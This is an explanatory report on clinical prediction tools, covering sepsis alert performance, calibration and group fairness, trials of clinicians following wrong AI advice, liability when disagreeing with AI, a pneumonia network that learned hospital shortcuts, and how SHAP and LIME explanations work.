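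Researchers often summarise a model's performance with the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. Much of the difference arose because the Michigan team used a stricter definition of sepsis and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

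Other hospitals got results close to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests covering 922,754 cases and reported an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. In another evaluation, Kamran and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, once they counted only scores from before treatment began, when a warning would have been most useful.

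### The revised model

The second version uses a different type of model, a different target and different training data. It predicts whether patients will meet the research definition of sepsis, and each health system trains it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases.

| | First version | Second version |
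|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Alerts that were correct | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. Its AUROCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that excluding scores from after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change performance, but excluding scores from after the first lactate test, another common response to suspected sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

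Even with local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to act on scores of 14 or more and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta on scores of 37 or more, so a score of 30 would call for action in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

It is still uncertain whether either version saves lives. In a before-and-after study of the first version, Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and heightened awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without helping anyone. The result for another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, is more encouraging. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes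 a system in which a high score automatically called the rapid response team. Fewer inpatients died with the system in place, though this association cannot prove that the alerts were the cause.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if its percentages match how often the outcome occurs. In Gitau's example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to a set of cases is right in about 70% of them. To check calibration, evaluators sort people by predicted risk and count how many at each risk level had the outcome. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each row contains equal numbers of people from groups A and B.

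| Predicted risk | Observed, everyone | Observed, group A | Observed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 38% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

A risk score can be perfectly calibrated across all patients but too high for group A and too low for group B, because the errors cancel out. This can happen when the data leave out something that affects risk and differs between the groups. It is also why a score can fail at a new hospital. If the developers' hospital treats equal numbers of both groups and the new one treats mostly group B, the score will regularly understate risk there.

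Epic's second model is not well calibrated even overall. At the hospitals studied in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Predicted and observed risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average, more than the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model can still rank patients usefully, but anyone who reads its score as a percentage will badly overestimate the risk.

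Checking calibration separately for each group helps, but it only tests the score against the recorded outcome. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied passed such a check for cost but failed it for illness. Wong and colleagues audited Epic's second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by differences in sepsis rates. However, their definition of sepsis includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians tended to overlook sepsis in some group, the audit would miss those cases too.

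A score that is calibrated for every group can still serve some groups worse than others. Suppose two care homes with 100 residents each use a calibrated score that puts each resident's risk of a fall at either 10% or 40%, and both give extra supervision to everyone at 40%. In the first home, half the residents are at 40%. Twenty of them will fall, along with five of the other 50, so the supervision covers 20 of the 25 residents who fall, or 80%. In the second home, only ten residents are at 40%. Four of them will fall, along with nine of the other 90, so the supervision covers 4 of the 13 who fall, or 31%.

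When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a score that makes mistakes cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain this in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was calibrated. Both could be correct, so people must also decide which standard a score should meet.

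### What "70% risk" describes

A risk of 70% means that about 70 of every 100 people with the same input data will have the outcome. Each person either will or won't have it, so a single case can't show that the figure was wrong.

Each person also belongs to many groups. A model that uses only a patient's age might put her risk of sepsis at 20%, while a second model that also uses her blood results puts it at 70%. Both can be perfectly calibrated, because each describes a different set of similar patients. In Michigan, a model that gave every patient a risk of 6.6% would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. A score based on more relevant information describes a group more similar to the patient, but it still describes a group.

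For the same reason, a carer who has information that the model lacks may be right to depart from a calibrated score. The patient with several flights of stairs at home belongs to a smaller group than the one the discharge algorithm placed him in, and patients in that smaller group probably do worse.

Some tools show only a label, without the percentage behind it. In Gitau's example, a classifier gives a borderline cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, and the software reports only "plasma cell". That label could contribute to a cancer diagnosis and chemotherapy. Gitau suggests that the model should decline to classify such a cell and refer it to an expert.

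### Is unaided judgment any better?

Human judgment has all these weaknesses too. A nurse who decides that a patient looks septic is relying on an idea of sepsis learned from particular patients on particular wards, and on a personal threshold for calling a doctor. Nobody writes these down, so they are harder to check than a model's target and threshold.

Statistical rules have usually done at least as well as clinicians when researchers have compared them directly. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and in all but one the rule roughly matched or beat the clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians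 were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians' experience made no consistent difference. The rules probably do better partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts, while people weigh those facts differently from day to day.

Meehl allowed for exceptions to a formula, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. The catheter that Hart found in Henderson was the same kind of fact. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

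These comparisons measure both algorithms and doctors against the recorded outcome, so they can't show whether it was the wrong outcome to predict. An algorithm that forecasts costs better than doctors do may not be better at recognising need.

In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors' review did far less to correct the algorithm's bias than changing its target did. Doctors saw information from the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The researchers could trace the fault to the target because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders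 can rarely get for a commercial tool.

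## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine?

The doctors in that programme could overrule the algorithm, but they did little to correct it. Cases like this can't show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody knows at the time which advice is bad. In a trial, the researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

The answer depends on what researchers count. *Automation bias* (Goddard et al., 2012), a review of research from medicine and other fields, looked at negative consultations, in which someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. In the medical studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Those figures partly reflect how accurate the tools were, because a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases can't mislead people in more than 10% of cases, however readily they believe it.

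The rate can differ a lot when researchers count only cases where the machine was wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### Trials with planted errors

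Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

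| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

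These figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a tool in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings.

Doctors can often choose whether to ask an LLM for advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into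 the recommendations for three of the cases.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the difference in those three was probably about twice the average. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

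The course clearly did not fully protect these physicians from following wrong advice. Sánchez notes that it is unknown whether the course helped them at all, because the trial had no untrained group.

Neither trial gave participants a chance to find out that the advice was bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) gave 223 physicians that chance in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with the same disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

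At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
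| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians saw plenty of evidence against the labels, but their own treatment choices made it hard to interpret. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only about 14 of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, but the first group had more recoveries because more of its patients had received the drug. In the second experiment, a physician could discover that the drug was useless only by seeing that untreated patients did just as well, but on average physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

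In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. The other experiments did not collect these ratings. This is another case in which people's stated trust was a poor predictor of how much they relied on a tool.

Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to clinical work, where doctors know far more about a patient than a label. They also had no group of physicians who saw patients without labels. The labels must explain why physicians treated the two kinds of patient differently, but in the second experiment many physicians might have believed the useless drug worked even without labels.

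### A working tool in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

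Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with the model's help. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the model's side of 25%. The model was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in the other 38.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the rates in Goddard and colleagues' review. The 560 include estimates that were wrong from the start and estimates for which the model was right, neither of which could become a negative consultation. The rate must therefore have been higher than 7% among cases in which the expert had been right and the model was wrong.

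The model may not have caused all 38 errors. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and an expert who looks at the same image twice will probably not give exactly the same answer. A second group that repeated the task without the model would have shown how many estimates cross the threshold anyway.

The model also made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. The error could fall even though bad changes outnumbered good ones, 38 to 29, because most estimates moved without crossing the 25% line.

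In their final estimates, the experts gave the model's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. Those with more experience relied on the model less. The time limit increased reliance on the model but not the number of harmful changes, which was 19 both with and without the limit. The limit seemed to make those changes worse, as the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it.

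### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, a trial in which doctors do badly after getting bad advice from a machine does not show an effect specific to machines. To show one, researchers have to give some participants the same bad advice from a person.

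In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with a short case history and diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

The physicians were much less accurate with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and whether the advice was labeled as AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Given inaccurate advice on two cases, 28% of the 138 radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. The 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who had less training in reading X-rays, were more vulnerable: 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists thought less of the advice when it carried the AI label,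 but inaccurate advice still made them less accurate.

In a second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Those who believed it came from an AI were somewhat more accurate overall, but the difference was not significant within either subgroup, radiologists or other physicians. Vinas and colleagues' work is consistent with this. In an earlier study, they gave a similar task to ordinary internet users without presenting the labels as AI-based, and the labels misled those people too.

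The objection seems largely correct. Gaube and colleagues might have missed a small effect of labelling advice as human or machine, but there is little sign here that physicians defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague. They are not very good at rejecting bad advice from either. "Automation bias" is therefore a misleading name for what Dratsch, Qazi and their colleagues found, if the term means a particular tendency to defer to machines.

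The source of the advice can still matter in practice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and that the two can then discuss their doubts. A tool may show its answer before the physician has formed a view, and the physician usually can't question it. A bad model can also repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals, so it can mislead far more people than a bad colleague on one ward.

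### Compared with no advice at all

Most of these trials compare people who received wrong advice with people who received right advice. This comparison can't isolate the harm done by wrong advice, because part of the difference between the groups comes from the benefit of right advice.

Let u be a clinician's accuracy with no advice, r the accuracy with right advice and w the accuracy with wrong advice. The gain from right advice is g = r − u and the loss from wrong advice is l = u − w. A trial with no unaided group measures only their sum:

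$$r - w = (r - u) + (u - w) = g + l$$

In Dratsch and colleagues' trial, the most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the machine's suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The trial doesn't show how much of this 36.8-point gap came from good suggestions raising their accuracy and how much from bad ones lowering it. If they would have got 75% right unaided, bad suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and good ones raised it by about 7. If they would have got only 50% right, bad suggestions lowered it by less than 5 points and good ones raised it by about 32.

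Rodman and Zwaan argue that researchers should ask whether a doctor working with AI does better than human reasoning alone, according to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their 2026 article. A small study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham included that comparison. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

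The readers caught a median of 71% of those 14 cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when they had the tool. The harm is clear here because the same readers had found many of these cancers without it.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear in 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. On one such image, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did with the tool. The tool had given its three marks on that image suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. The study was a pilot and its cases contained far more errors than a reader would meet at work, but it suggests that a tool's misses can be more dangerous than its false alarms.

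The effect of a tool also depends on the clinician's skill. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older analysis of computer-aided detection by Povyakalo and colleagues, which found opposite effects that an average over all readers would have hidden. The tool raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers.

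Screening tools may still do more good than harm overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard reading found 5.0. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common in the AI group. The tool probably led some radiologists to overlook cancers it had not flagged, but it helped them find more cancers overall.

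### How accurate does a tool have to be?

With g and l, we can work out when a fallible tool is worth having. Suppose it is right in a share p of cases. It then adds g to the clinician's accuracy in those cases and subtracts l in the rest, so it helps on average if

$$pg > (1-p)\,l, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The break-even point is 40/(10 + 40), or 80%.

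| Share of advice that is right | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | −5 points |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | +5 points |
| 95% | +7.5 points |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a tool that is right three times out of four can make good clinicians less accurate. Good clinicians get most cases right unaided, so they have few errors for the tool to correct and many right answers that its wrong advice could change. The break-even point is lower for clinicians who are less accurate unaided. For the experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, the break-even point would be about 80% if they were 75% accurate unaided, but only 12% if they were 50% accurate.

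The formula treats g and l as fixed, but they probably aren't. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that checks prescriptions, notes that people become less able to catch a tool's failures as the tool becomes more accurate. With the numbers above, improving a tool from 85% to 90% accuracy should double the average benefit, from 2.5 to 5 points. But if users check less and the loss from each wrong answer grows from 40 to 60 points, the benefit rises only to 3.

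Clinicians who use AI may also get worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the decline is real, a tool will look increasingly helpful compared with unaided clinicians, partly because the clinicians have got worse.

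Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, so a tool above the break-even point could still do more harm than good if it mostly prevented false alarms and its errors were mostly missed cancers.

Some recent systems are so accurate that deferring to them would usually be right. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published that month in *Science*. The system and generalist physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

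A doctor who disagrees with such a system should accept its answer unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. Suppose that in 100 emergency cases the system is right in 80 and the doctor in 47. At most 20 of the doctor's correct answers can be in cases the system got wrong. If all 20 are, then both are right in 27 cases and only the system is right in 53. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least 53 times out of 73, or 73% of the time. The same reasoning gives at least 79% for the hard cases.

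Deferring to MAI-DxO assumes that the system does as well with real patients and that the doctor knows nothing important that it doesn't. The case for deferring also doesn't carry over to other tools. Most of the sepsis alerts in the previous section were false, so a doctor who got used to deferring to MAI-DxO would do badly by deferring to those too.

A perspective essay in JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so a doctor's supervision could make care worse. The trials of wrong advice don't refute this, because they measure what happens when a tool errs, and a doctor who overrides a very good tool will mostly be overriding correct answers.

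### Good advice that clinicians don't use

A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, shows how much accuracy clinicians can lose by not following good advice. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases using either ordinary reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%.

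The physicians would therefore have done much better by copying the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest several reasons why the physicians didn't gain more. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions. The trial did not test these explanations.

Doctors in a busy department may not look at the advice at all. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a tool that combines several LLMs. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Use of the tool still fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

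Doctors also used the tool less as a shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance four hours later. Doctors were more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation, so they had not given up on it altogether.

It is not clear that this harmed patients. They stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the researchers found no adverse events. The doctors may have stopped opening the tool because it saved them little time.

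Pressure seems to have made these doctors rely on their tool less, whereas the pathologists relied on their model more when they had only ten seconds. This is probably because the pathologists had the model's figure in front of them, and using it took less effort than ignoring it, while the emergency department doctors had to make an effort to open their tool. Busy people may over-rely on advice that appears automatically and neglect advice they have to look for.

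Rejecting a tool's output can also be right. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-protection tool described in the first section to show staff the wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

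These screeners did better than most of the physicians in the trials, perhaps because they had more information. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A radiologist reading an unclear mammogram has little besides the image to check a suggested rating against. The Allegheny study also observed people at work, where real families and their own professional responsibility were at stake, which may have made them more careful than participants in an online experiment.

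### The legal risk of disagreeing

Fear of a lawsuit may also lead doctors to follow a tool they don't believe. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a growth in a patient's chest and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

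In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The result was similar in the chest case, a missed lung cancer, where 79% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

A radiologist may have a legal reason to act on an AI flag even when she is fairly sure it is false. If she ignores the flag and is wrong, a jury may judge her more harshly than if there had been no AI. If she orders another scan and it finds nothing, the patient has had an unnecessary test, but the radiologist is unlikely to be sued for it. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. In a study of how often clinicians follow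 wrong advice, this radiologist would look over-reliant even though she judged the tool correctly.

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it.

These cases were imaginary, and courts have set few precedents. But the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol, cited by Sánchez.

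Clinicians may still be held liable when they follow the tool. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the hospitals that adopt it. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients.

Radiologists can reduce the risk by forming their own opinion first. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's group, again about a brain bleed that an AI had flagged and a radiologist had missed. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then with it than when there had been only one reading. But a second reading takes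 time, and one of the main benefits of AI in the Swedish screening trial was a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

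## What does opaque reasoning hide, and do explanations reveal it?

Clinicians could reject wrong advice more easily if they could see how a tool arrived at it, but often they can't. Jenna Burrell sorted the reasons into three kinds in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring summarise these as deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the size or complexity of the model (*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, 2026).

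A company that conceals its model could publish it, and a statistician could explain a published formula to a nurse who can't follow it. Neither remedy would explain a large neural network's decisions. The pneumonia detector described below has 6,963,081 parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. An expert could read them all and still not know why the network flagged a particular X-ray.

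Anders Søgaard, whom Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite, divides this last kind of opacity into two. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input produces a given output. A model can have one without the other. For example, a short scoring formula is easy to apply by hand even if nobody can say why training gave age a weight of 3 and not 4. A nurse treating a patient needs to understand the inference, while a developer fixing a fault also needs to know what in the data caused it.

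### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied none of the training data.

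Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A model that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, counting ties as half. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and the NIH supplied 80% of those without, so ranking by hospital would put 73% of such pairs in the right order. Another 25% of pairs would tie because both X-rays came from the same hospital. Adding half of the ties to the 73% gives about 0.86.

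The network found some real signs of disease, since it could rank patients within a single hospital, with AUROCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. To test whether it also relied on which hospital a patient came from, Zech and colleagues retrained it on samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

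| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger clue to a patient's chance of pneumonia, the network did better in the usual kind of test and worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

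A network trained to recognise the hospital did so for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places. One clue was a metal marker that technicians put in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but the marker wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

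This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A formula might contain the same error, such as adding points for the ward a patient is on, but anyone who read the formula would see those points and could question them. A reader could not find the shortcut this way in the network, because none of its seven million parameters is labeled "hospital".

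Testing doesn't necessarily expose the fault either. Developers usually hold back part of their data for the test, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that this part often contains the same misleading cues as the rest. A radiologist at Mount Sinai would have even less chance of noticing, because she only reads X-rays from Mount Sinai and never sees how the score changes from one hospital to another. High scores will often be right, because pneumonia is common there, and the wrong ones will look like ordinary false alarms.

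Newer models still pick up this kind of information. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined large models that developers adapt to many medical tasks. A simple classifier using the models' internal representations of chest X-rays could identify the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution out of 37 with 46.6%. However, a model can contain such information without relying on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions.

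Even with full access to a model, it is difficult to tell whether it uses the text printed on an X-ray to make a diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of a common image model that focused on the corner of the picture, where hospitals print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Further training on X-rays barely changed this. They then switched off this component and two similar ones in a diagnostic model. The model's answer changed for 9.8% of the X-rays with the corner focus and 11.7% of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components must carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a model that registers the text and does not use it in diagnosis.

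### How explanation methods work

Most attempts to make opaque models understandable use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has produced its output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs.

In an invented example, a sepsis model has only two inputs, whether the patient's blood pressure is low and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Both are true of one patient, and the model puts her risk at 40%. SHAP estimates what the model would predict without each input by filling the gap with values from other patients and averaging the results.

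| What the model knows about the patient | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Low blood pressure only | 16% |
| Antibiotic order only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

The antibiotic order adds 10 points if the model learns of it first and 24 if it learns of it second. SHAP takes the average of the two:

$$\phi_{\text{antibiotics}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 16) = 17$$

The same calculation gives blood pressure 13 points, and 10 + 17 + 13 makes 40. With more inputs, SHAP averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

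This explanation would be useful to a nurse because it shows that the largest contribution to the score came from a doctor's decision to treat. The score therefore partly reflects what staff already know, as the score from Epic's first sepsis model did.

But SHAP can give the same values for models that make different predictions. Imagine a second model that gives 23% for low blood pressure alone and 27% for the antibiotic order alone, with the other two figures unchanged. SHAP would again report 13 and 17 points, although the two models give different predictions for a patient when only her blood pressure is known. A large contribution also doesn't mean that the input causes the illness. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a 2026 review that covers AI in heart care for cancer patients, stresses that SHAP describes what influences the model, not the biology.

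LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of a patient's record and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real record. The explanation can depend on how large the alterations are. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% when lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, is below 2, and 40% when it is above. For a patient at 2.5, copies that vary lactate by up to 0.3 all score 40%, so lactate seems not to matter. If the copies vary it by up to 1, some fall below 2 and score 10%, so lactate looks important.

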